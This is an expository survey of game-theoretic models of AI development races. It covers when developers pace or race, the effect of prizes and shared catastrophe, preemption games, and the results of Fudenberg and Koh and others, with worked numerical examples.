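In a short race between two developers, mutual safety leaves both better off once p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is the unsafe developer's speed. At a speed of 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent. But safe behaviour spreads only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 percent at the same speed. Between these thresholds, imitation leads to carelessness even though both developers would gain from safety. The copier doesn't narrow this gap. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer who wins.

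*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an earlier draft by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), reports that in a 100-round race with p_r at 75 percent, always-unsafe developers make up 81 percent of the population in the long run and copiers 9 percent. The draft concludes that reciprocity is enough to keep development safe when supremacy is distant, even if unsafe work is hard to detect, but irrelevant when supremacy is near.

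The result for long races depends partly on how the model treats the copier. With no monitoring, copiers hold off careless developers once p_r passes 25 percent, while developers who are always safe need it to pass 64 percent. However, the payoff formula leaves out the disaster risk for copiers, even those that spend almost the whole race copying an unsafe rival. Applying the same risk to copiers would raise their threshold from 25 to 50 percent, which is still below the 64 percent for developers who are always safe.

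Fifty percent is also the threshold at which two developers in a long race do better by being safe. In the later version of the model, long races may therefore sometimes call for more risk-taking. That conclusion is based only on the developers' own payoffs, so including harm to the public could reverse it.

### Punishing during the race

If retaliation comes too late in a short race, slowing the careless developer at once might work better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers who always act safely and slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, which also slows them somewhat. They might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. If the punishment is strong enough to stop the careless developer altogether, and the prize is large, punishers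 prevail wherever safety is better for everyone but carelessness would otherwise spread.

Strong punishment also suppresses risk-taking when the danger is low and going faster would benefit everyone. Rewards avoid this problem when safe developers give them by helping each other speed up.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models another way to sustain restraint, a voluntary pledge. Two developers can agree beforehand to act safely, and only those who break the agreement are punished, by either their rival or an institution. When the risk is low, developers who openly refuse to commit prevail. As it rises, those who commit and punish violators prevail instead, and at high risk developers act safely without any agreement. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers who pledge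 and then cheat survive. Because the pledge is binding once made, the result supports enforceable agreements more than tacit restraint.

### Do developers imitate or calculate?

In all of these models, a strategy spreads because it has earned more, not because anyone has foreseen its effects. A real company considering a breach would try to anticipate how its rivals would respond, and it has no past AGI races from which to learn which strategy wins. Imitation better describes many firms competing in many smaller markets, where they can see which practices have worked.

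Developers who calculated their payoffs in the race above, instead of imitating others, would reach much the same result about reciprocity. In the 100-round race, a developer facing a copier expects 68 from being careless and 51 from being safe, so it chooses carelessness. In the million-round race, it expects 0.9 from being careless and 1.0 from being safe, so two copiers have no reason to become careless. But two developers who are both always unsafe could remain so, because either would earn only 0.6 by switching to unconditional safety. Han and colleagues can estimate how often a population ends up in each of these states because their model assumes imitation. Developers who reason strategically would have to form expectations about each other, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

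## The case that a decisive prize undoes restraint

The threat of retaliation stops restraining developers if they know when the race will end, or if one of them may win so much that its rivals can no longer hurt it.

### Reasoning back from a known last round

In the game from the first section, each developer gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Suppose two developers know that they will play it exactly ten times. Neither can be punished later for racing in round ten, so both race in that round. In round nine, each knows that its rival will race in round ten whatever happens now, so pacing brings no later benefit and both race again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Each developer ends up with 10 in total, but would have had 30 if both had paced in every round.

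Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It holds even for players who value the last round as much as the first, and it holds whether the game has ten rounds or a thousand. People in experiments often cooperate in such games anyway, at least until the end is near.

If nobody knows which round is the last, the unraveling argument has no round to start from. If the chance of another round is constant and at least 50 percent, the grim trigger works as before. But the chance may fall over time. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which it starts near certainty and falls gradually towards 50 percent. In this prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0. If a lone cheater gets 4, the threat of permanent defection needs a chance of at least 50 percent, so restraint can last. If the cheater gets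 5, the threat needs at least 60 percent. Everyone can foresee that the chance will drop below that level, so restraint unravels from that point back to the first round, however slowly the chance falls.

An AI race may look more like this example than like a game with a constant chance of continuing. If developers all foresee a time when the race will probably end within a round, that could undo restraint now, even if none of them knows the date.

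### When restraint survives a known end

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that cooperation can survive a known end. Their proof applies when every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game. The players can then promise to play the better equilibrium in the last rounds if everyone has cooperated, and threaten to play the worse one if anyone has cheated. Both the promise and the threat are credible because nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so its players can't make such a threat.

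Suppose the last two rounds of the race are more dangerous, so that a lone racer expects 2 in each instead of 5. Both pacing and both racing are now equilibria in those rounds, worth 3 and 1 per round to each developer. In the last ordinary round, a developer still gains 2 by racing alone. But if its rival responds by racing in both dangerous rounds, that developer loses 2 in each of them. Restraint holds if the discount factor is above about 0.62. More dangerous final rounds can therefore help sustain restraint in the earlier ones.

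Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, weakened the condition further. It can be enough for one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at first, if the threat of the lower one can make that player reward or punish the next player. But these threats may not hold if the players can renegotiate, a problem Benoit and Krishna (1993) examined in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*. Racing through two dangerous rounds hurts the punisher as well, so both sides would rather overlook the breach.

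A shared sum at the end of the game can also provide the threat. In another of Benoît and Krishna's examples, two players pay into a joint account and must agree at the end on how to divide it. If they name different splits, neither gets anything. Every agreed split is therefore an equilibrium, including one that gives a cheater nothing. In the ten-round game above, an account worth 6 at the time of the last round would be enough, because cheating in that round gains 2 and forfeits a share of 3. The account doesn't have to grow with the number of rounds, but the share a cheater loses must be worth more than the gain from cheating.

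### Adding a prize to the game

Now suppose a developer can win the whole competition. The two developers play without a known last round and have a discount factor of 0.9. In any round, either can make a surprise sprint, which has a 20 percent chance of winning a prize with a present value of W and ending the game. Both follow a grim trigger, so if the sprint fails, they race in every later round.

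Joint pacing is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each developer, as before. A developer that sprints gets 5 at once. With probability 0.8 it fails to win and gets 1 in every round from the next one on. Those payments are worth 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9 today, so they add 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The chance of winning adds 0.2W. In total, the sprint is worth

5 + 7.2 + 0.2W = 12.2 + 0.2W

Restraint therefore holds only if 30 ≥ 12.2 + 0.2W. Subtracting 12.2 leaves 17.8 ≥ 0.2W, so W can be no more than 89.

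That is nearly thirty rounds' worth of joint pacing, so a prize can be large without breaking the restraint. But the limit depends heavily on the sprint's chance of winning, falling to 41 if the chance is 50 percent and rising to 329 if it is 5 percent. More patient developers can resist a larger prize of fixed value, up to about 1,080 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Patience helps much less if the prize is lasting dominance, because a patient developer also values that dominance more. Suppose the winner gets a fixed payoff in every later round, forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint holds if that payoff is at most about 9.9 a round. As the discount factor approaches 1, this maximum rises only to 11. Above 11, which is less than four times the payoff from joint pacing, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint.

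The odds of a successful sprint probably improve as AGI gets closer, which brings back the unravelling. With a prize of 60, pacing is worth 30, while sprinting is worth 24.2 if the chance of winning is 20 percent and 39.5 if it is 50 percent. If both developers know roughly when the odds will reach 50 percent, that moment works like a known last round. Each expects the other to sprint then, so neither gains much by holding back before then.

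### Tan's preemption game

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that the size of a disaster has no effect on the decision to race. He models two states developing AGI as a preemption game, in which players choose when to act and each fears that the other will act first. The first state to deploy AGI is the leader. AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and the follower gets a share S of its value. Otherwise, each state loses D in a disaster. More time spent on safety research raises π.

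The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal. The term (1 − π)D appears in both and cancels, leaving V = I/((1 − 2S)π). A player prefers to lead when V is above this threshold. The threshold does not depend on D, the loss from ruin, but it does depend on the probability of ruin, since it rises as π falls.

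Whether leading is worth anything in itself is a separate matter. The leader's payoff is positive only when V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), and this threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the values between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If I is 10, π is 0.5 and the winner takes everything, the thresholds are as follows:

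| Cost of ruin to each side (D) | Leading beats following above | Leading pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

The region widens as the disaster gets worse. When V is 60 and D is 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back keeps the status quo, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

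The result depends on what the rival does if a player holds back. A player sure that its rival would never deploy could wait and lose nothing, which is better than losing 30. But Tan assumes that the race is already underway and that the rival will accelerate by default. He sees this as the difference between his model and that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries decide beforehand whether to race and high costs can make restraint stable.

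Backward induction offers some support for his assumption. Suppose both sides expect V to keep rising past 120 while π stays at 0.5. At 120 the leader breaks even, so somebody will deploy. At 119, each side would rather lose 0.5 as leader than 50 as follower, so it would deploy a little earlier. The same reasoning applies at each lower value down to 20. The argument fails if the value of AGI may stop rising before it reaches 120 or if safety research is likely to catch up.

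One of Tan's two proposals for closing the region is a liability that falls only on the leader. A developer would post collateral before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because the follower doesn't pay, the liability doesn't cancel out. Tan sets it at 2D, so that the leader counts its rival's loss as well as its own. In the example with D at 100, this raises the deployment threshold from 20 to 220. A liability of D would be enough to close the region. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral on the scale of a global catastrophe, and that a developer might consider dominance worth the forfeit, but he expects even a partial liability to help.

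The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that passes part of the gains to the loser. With the same numbers, giving the follower a share of about 45 percent closes the region. But a winner strong enough to dominate its rival could also refuse to share. Prize-sharing is easiest to enforce when the prize isn't decisive, but that is also when it is needed least. Tan expects warning shots to fail as well, because they leave the prize intact.

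### Does it matter who deploys?

The cost of ruin drops out of the choice between leading and following only if ruin is equally likely whoever deploys. Tan relaxes this assumption for a player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's. For that player, leading has an extra benefit, which he calls the saviour premium, equal to D times the difference in the probability of safety. With D at 100, a player that puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent gains a premium of 10. This offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player prefers leading to following at any value of V. Because the premium grows with D, the players who worry most about a disaster can be the most eager to lead.

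The same term has the opposite effect if going first means testing less. Suppose a player has a 50 percent chance of safety if it rushes, while its rival would have a 60 percent chance. The threshold for leading then rises from 20 to 40 when D is 100 and to 220 when D is 1,000, so a larger disaster now discourages leading. Tan leaves this out because he evaluates leading and following at the same moment. If one side's decision to hold back gave the other an extra year for safety research, following would be less dangerous than his formula implies.

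In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, racing lowers the winner's safety level and so raises the chance of losing control, which means the cost of that loss affects whether a country should race. Between evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, a mutual pause is stable if losing control costs more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, a country should pause even if its rival races, because it still has an 18 percent chance of winning and would then win safely. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning safely, the two thresholds fall to about 0.3 and 3.9.

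In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that danger can matter. He extends a series of game models to include accumulating risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's result is best read as describing the last moment of a race, when the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system and holding back changes nothing.

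### How much of the race the prize explains

Gan estimates how much of the incentive to race comes from the prize. He models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three laboratories race, but would last 69 months under a common rule on research spending that maximised their joint payoff.

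He asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. The answer for a racing laboratory is 8.3 percent a month, which has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent, because later profits are worth less.
- The hazard externality accounts for 0.50 percent. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it needs three times the reduction.
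- The contest accounts for 7.5 percent, because a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of the commercial prize.

Under a common rule only the 0.25 percent remains. Everyone arrives together, so nobody gains on a rival by speeding up.

The contest dominates this sum because of how Gan sets its strength. He assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then makes the contest strong enough that they choose to. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the externality can't explain. The figure shows how strong the prize would have to be to justify that speed if laboratories saw the danger as he does. Laboratories that underestimated the danger would race as fast for a weaker prize.

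The effect of the prize on the chance of catastrophe is less lopsided, because it depends on which cause he removes first:

| | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing laboratories | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

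Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the 6 percent risk under the common rule. If laboratories already count all the danger they add, removing the contest cuts the risk only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share is 65 percent. The two causes reinforce each other, since a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. If Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent instead, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second, and 44 percent on average.

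The prize in this model isn't decisive. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. Halving the strength of the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 percent. A prize can therefore drive a dangerous race well before it is large enough to end the competition. Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

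### How decisive and how lasting a lead would be

The argument that the prize is decisive depends on AI speeding up its own development. Tan expects AGI to design better versions of itself and replace human thinking at almost no extra cost, so that a small lead would grow into military, economic and political dominance. He therefore sets the follower's share close to zero. Even a brief lead could be decisive if the leader used it to disable rival projects.

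Others doubt that a lead would last. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) accepts that the first to reach advanced AI might gain a decisive advantage, but points out that espionage, independent discovery or proliferation could end it. Falling barriers to entry also make it harder for today's leaders to rely on their resources. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser of a race might still build its own system, in which case the winner would face a rival again and the danger would continue.

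Restraint depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. In the prize calculation above, suppose the winner gets 20 a round while the lead lasts, after which both sides race and get 1 a round each. A five-round lead is then worth about 79 today, which is under the limit of 89, so restraint survives. A seven-round lead is worth about 98 and a permanent one 180, so restraint fails in both cases.

States can also try to make the prize smaller. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI, regardless of who develops the technology first, by making its own systems more resilient and developing ways to counter new military capabilities. If such defences worked, coming second would be less harmful, and states would have less reason to race.

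Even if the prize is decisive, racing for it may be a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race is self-defeating if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, the same assumptions that motivate the race. They expect such a race to raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the AI, and the undermining of liberal democracy.

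There is little evidence on how long an AI lead would last, and developers' behaviour depends more on what they believe about this than on the truth. A government that wrongly expects a permanent lead has the same reason to rush as one that is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

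## The case that shared danger makes rivals pace themselves

If a disaster would ruin every developer, each one has its own reason to avoid it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when this reason is strong enough for profit-maximising firms to slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Their answer depends mainly on how the danger of racing compares with the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing.

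### Capability, safety and profit

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research and society's preparedness advance at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, and set a threshold for how much capability is safe.

The danger depends only on the leading firm's capability. Let D be the amount by which that capability exceeds the safety threshold. The hazard of disaster is zero until D is positive, may jump at the threshold, and never falls as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

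Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its capability and A_j is its rival's. Racing adds α to the growth rate of a firm's profit, and a racing rival subtracts β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so danger is a firm's only reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh's main example has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is five years, racing adds 40 percent a year to a firm's own growth and takes 20 percent off its rival's, as in the earlier example of a credible grim trigger. The discount rate is then a steep 60 percent a year.

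Two firms racing from the threshold move away from it at speed 1 − g, so the hazard can rise throughout the race. To describe the whole race with one number, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is worth under the real, changing hazard. If R is the value of that race per unit of current profit, then

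λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β)

The effective hazard is an average of the hazards along the race, with each date weighted by the discounted profit a firm expects to earn then. In the example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. The effective hazard is 0.9, although two firms that race for one unit of time face a hazard of 3.2 by the end and an 80 percent chance of disaster over that time.

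### Racing and pacing strategies

Fudenberg and Koh focus on Markov perfect equilibria, where the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. They compare two pairs of strategies. In one, the racing profile, both firms race in every situation.

Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it draws level. Level firms race if they are below the threshold, advance at speed g once they reach it, and pause until safety catches up if they are somewhat above it. If they are far above it, they race on. In the example, this happens from about 0.65 above the threshold, where safety would need 1.3 units of time to catch up. The firms would have only about a 7 percent chance of surviving that wait, so they do better to race on and collect profits while they can.

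Under the pacing profile, the leader chooses its best response to a follower that is racing to catch up. The leader can slow down at once, race a little further and then pause, or race forever.

### Three regimes

Suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold. If both firms race, its profit grows at α − β, which is 1 in the example. If it slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, its profit grows at gα − β, which is 0. Slowing alone therefore costs it (1 − g)α, or 1.0, in growth. If both firms slow, their profits grow at g(α − β), or 0.5, so slowing together costs each only (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. In return they avoid the effective hazard. These two costs are the cutoffs between the regimes:

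| Effective hazard | Racing profile is an equilibrium | Level firms at the threshold can pace forever |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

To see why, consider a leader at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety, its racing rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. What happens next depends on the rival. Fudenberg and Koh give the leader's payoffs, per unit of its current profit, for racing on (0.3448) and for slowing against a rival that always races (0.3396) when the effective hazard is 0.9. Their formulas also give the other values:

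| Effective hazard | Race on | Slow until level, then both race | Slow until level, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At 0.3, a firm does best to keep racing whatever its rival does later. Joint pacing can't last even between level firms, for whom it is worth 0.4 each. Either firm could guarantee itself at least 0.4348 by racing ahead from the threshold, because as the new leader it would face the same hazard as in a joint race and earn at least as much.

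At 0.9, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival will always race, slowing down brings only a short period of safety and gives up the lead, so the leader keeps racing. If the rival will pace once they are level, slowing down is clearly better. Either expectation can hold in equilibrium, much as in the Trust world of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and both firms prefer the equilibrium in which they pace.

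At 1.2, the leader slows down even if its rival will race again, because a brief period of safety is worth more to it than the lead. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that in the one-shot model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm must credibly commit to caution before its rivals will slow. The leader at 1.2 needs no such commitment, because the danger alone makes slowing worthwhile.

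Even in the third regime, a firm that is level with a rival certain to race can't reduce the danger by slowing. The racing profile fails as an equilibrium only because racing would also have to be the best choice when one firm leads, and it isn't. The pacing profile doesn't guarantee safety from every starting point either. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff and the leader starts above the threshold. The leader's best plan is to race further into danger before pausing, which delays the point at which its rival catches up.

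### Close rivals and fierce rivals

In the middle regime, whether the leader slows depends on the size of its lead. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold does better by slowing than by racing forever only if its lead is below about 0.29, or roughly a year and a half of full-speed development if the time unit is five years. With a longer lead, it would have to go slowly alone for too long before its rival reached the threshold and slowed too. The follower therefore has another reason to race, because falling further behind makes the leader less willing to wait.

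This reverses a result from the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more care when its lead is wide. Here a lead brings continuing profit, and slowing down gives up that lead.

Fiercer rivalry also makes joint pacing easier to sustain. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it widens as firms do more harm to each other's profits. If β rose from 1 to 1.9, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper one would stay at 1.0. The firms would then gain almost nothing by racing together, but neither would be any more willing to slow down alone.

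### Faster safety, greater danger and more patience

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience can only expand the range in which pacing is an equilibrium and shrink the range in which racing is.

Faster safety progress makes racing more attractive by lowering the hazard that racing firms face, but less attractive by narrowing the difference in growth between racing and pacing. In the main example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.62. The upper cutoff falls further, from 1.0 to 0.6, so the hazard now exceeds it and the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

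However, faster safety progress may not be enough to rule out racing when the danger is mild. If the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance in this example, the racing profile remains an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1. Greater danger has a more direct effect. With g again at 0.5, both profiles are equilibria when the hazard rises by between about 2.9 and 7.5 per unit of distance. Below that range, only the racing profile is an equilibrium, and above it, only the pacing profile is.

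Patience matters because the hazard grows during a race, and patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part. In the main example, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, so the racing profile is again not an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience does not affect which profiles are equilibria.

### When firms can use the whole history

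Firms may also reward or punish each other for past behaviour, so Fudenberg and Koh look for results that hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, including those with elaborate threats.

When the danger is low, they show that level firms at the threshold always race forever, provided the firms discount the future heavily enough that r + λ_eff exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). The right-hand side is 5 when α = 2 and β = 1. Since the effective hazard λ_eff must also be below 0.5, r must be above 4.5, or 90 percent a year if the time unit is five years. For more patient firms, the theorem leaves open whether some partial restraint could survive, but permanent joint pacing could not, because each firm would do better by racing.

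For the case where the danger is high, Fudenberg and Koh work out a minimum payoff that each firm can secure in any equilibrium. Suppose two firms are level and one of them pauses. Its rival becomes the leader and controls the danger. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has reason to avoid one, and this also protects the firm that paused. That better outcome can then raise the minimum at earlier points in the game. They repeat the step until the minimum stops rising.

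This minimum limits the chance of disaster, because if firms took too much risk, their expected profits would be too small to give both of them what each can secure alone. The method requires r > α and g > 1/2. It is cautious because it credits the firm that pauses with only a fraction of its rival's payoff, as little as a quarter if r = 3, α = 2 and β = 1. If the minimum exceeds the payoff from joint racing, perpetual racing can't be an equilibrium outcome.

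Fudenberg and Koh also prove that a grim trigger can sustain pacing under a wider class of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that cap, two level firms can pace forever if and only if each values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing at every point along the way. The cap makes the threat to race credible. No harsher threat is available, because a firm can always secure the payoff from joint racing by racing itself.

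With the main model's exponential profits, the threat of an endless race (a grim trigger) can sustain permanent pacing only if danger meets the same lower cutoff. It therefore doesn't make pacing possible at lower levels of danger than strategies that ignore the past. Under the pacing profile, nobody punishes a firm that sprints ahead. Its rival catches up, and they return to pacing. Sprinting isn't worthwhile because the firm can keep its lead only by continuing to race and staying in danger. The dynamic model supports pacing here more by letting firms respond to a rival's progress than by letting them retaliate. All these results assume that firms see each other's progress immediately, and pacing is harder to sustain if internal models stay hidden for a time.

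### Why Tan reaches the opposite conclusion

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan also models two players and a disaster that strikes both, but concludes that the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to race. He expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can pace themselves without any agreement.

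The size of the catastrophe doesn't explain the difference. Tan lets the loss be arbitrarily large, while a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model costs a firm only its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took into account some of the harm to society.

The models differ most importantly in what a player achieves by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back leaves the danger unchanged because the rival deploys instead, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down lowers the hazard for both firms. Tan's result also holds in their model when a firm is level with a rival that always races. Tan assumes by default that the rival will accelerate, so his states behave like firms in Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium. In their model, whether a firm accelerates depends on what it expects the other to do.

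The models' results also depend on the prize. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game and leaves the follower with almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a lead of 0.1 earns about 1.35 times as much as its rival, and the rival can catch up as soon as the leader slows, so a firm that gives up its lead loses some profit but stays in the competition.

Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to later research, but his discussion of monitoring brings the two accounts closer. He expects that if a state could verify that its rival was a long way from being able to deploy, it would put safety first until the rival came close, and both would then sprint.

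Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to today's commercial competition, in which companies earn money from a succession of models and often overtake one another. Tan's assumptions seem closer to a race for a final breakthrough that rivals could not match. If firms expected the first kind of competition to turn into the second, they could stop pacing themselves before the change came, just as players in a repeated game abandon restraint early when they know which round is the last.

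### What the model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh prove these results for two firms. With three or more, a single firm that kept racing could keep the hazard high for everyone, so a leader would gain less by slowing. A result in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, is somewhat reassuring on this point. In that model, a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger ends once everyone has stopped. They show that if firms see immediately when others stop, the technology never advances past the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen.

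Suppose that a firm's own progress adds 40 percent a year to its profit growth, and that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each year of development. With exponential profits, both firms stop after four years, when the hazard reaches 0.4 a year and cancels the gain from continuing. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it, and the last one left also prefers to stop. But it requires every firm to be confident that the others are rational, and it can fail if one of them might never stop.

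*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* takes the speed of safety progress as given. The step from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example was enough to rule out the racing profile, so letting firms influence that speed could change the outcome. Firms that could pay for safety research might leave it to each other, because a higher threshold protects both. But a leader at the threshold could profit from raising it, since the leader could then develop faster without danger. The model also gives both firms the same top speed, so a follower always catches a leader that slows down, and no breakthrough can make one firm permanently faster.

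Finally, the model assumes that both firms know exactly how the hazard depends on capability. Above the threshold, the hazard can rise at a constant or slowing rate, but not an accelerating one. Real developers disagree widely about the danger, and this could prevent pacing even if one of them is worried enough to slow down. In the main example, a firm that puts the effective hazard at 0.4 expects a payoff of 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from joint pacing. It will race even if its rival puts the hazard at 0.9 and is ready to pace. Neither firm in the model learns anything that could change its mind.

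## The case that learning about risk changes the race

Developers who disagree about the danger of AI may change their minds as they build it. They can learn how hard alignment is, and therefore how dangerous their systems are likely to be. Research can uncover this difficulty but can't change it. Developers can also learn how to make systems safe, which changes the danger itself.

A developer has a reason to slow down if it finds alignment harder than it expected, and to speed up if it finds it easier. Progress in making systems safe gives every developer a reason to wait, because the same system will be less dangerous to release later. But waiting helps a developer only if it can still win when it is ready to release.

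### What waiting is worth

Choi and colleagues begin with a model of one company over two periods. The company's AI is either safe or unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each period it is on the market, while an unsafe one causes an accident as soon as the company releases it, and the company must pay for part of the harm.

Suppose the system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe and an accident would cost the company 4. With only one period, the company would expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, and wouldn't release it. With two periods, it can release the system now and withdraw it after an accident. It then expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4, or 0.2, so releasing now is better than never releasing.

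The company can also spend the first period testing. If tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 4, or 0.46. Testing first is the best choice even though it gives up a period of profit. If the tests caught fewer than about 58 percent of unsafe systems, the company would do better to release now.

Learning can therefore make a company bolder or more cautious than it would be in a one-shot game. A company that can learn from a release and withdraw a system that proves harmful has a reason to release early, whereas one that can learn from tests has a reason to wait. Without the option to withdraw, the company would bear the harm in both periods, and releasing now would be worth −1.

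In Balmaceda's (2025) *Competition and Sequential Research and Development*, firms pay to gather noisy evidence about an idea before irrevocably deciding whether to use it or drop it. A firm keeps investigating while its belief about the idea lies between two thresholds, and tougher competition generally makes it investigate for longer. However, the model doesn't include a winner-takes-all prize or the risk of a shared disaster.

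### What a quiet period teaches

The company in the example above can act on what it learned because it survives its accident. Nobody could do that after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so developers can learn about the worst dangers only from evidence they get beforehand, such as calculations, tests and smaller accidents.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. *Safety Not Guaranteed* recounts that physicists remained worried until the Trinity test in 1945, although Teller's calculations turned out to be flawed. Before the test, they could reassure themselves only by calculation, and a test that confirmed the fear would have left nobody alive to learn from it.

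The absence of a disaster is also evidence. Suppose a developer puts a 30 percent chance on a hazard rate of 1.5 per unit of time and a 70 percent chance on a rate of 0.2. If the unit is five years, as in the earlier examples, these rates are 0.30 and 0.04 a year. The chance of getting through half a unit without a disaster is exp(−0.75), or 47 percent, at the high rate and exp(−0.1), or 90 percent, at the low one. If no disaster happens in that time, Bayes' rule gives the developer a new probability for the high rate of

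(0.3 × 0.47) / (0.3 × 0.47 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 18 percent

After a full unit without a disaster, the probability is 10 percent.

The developer is right to update in this way, but it can still be wrong about the danger. If the hazard is 1.5, the developer has a 47 percent chance of surviving the first half unit, and if it survives, it will be more confident of its safety than when it started. Unless someone sees a smaller accident or a worrying test result, only the disaster itself can correct that belief.

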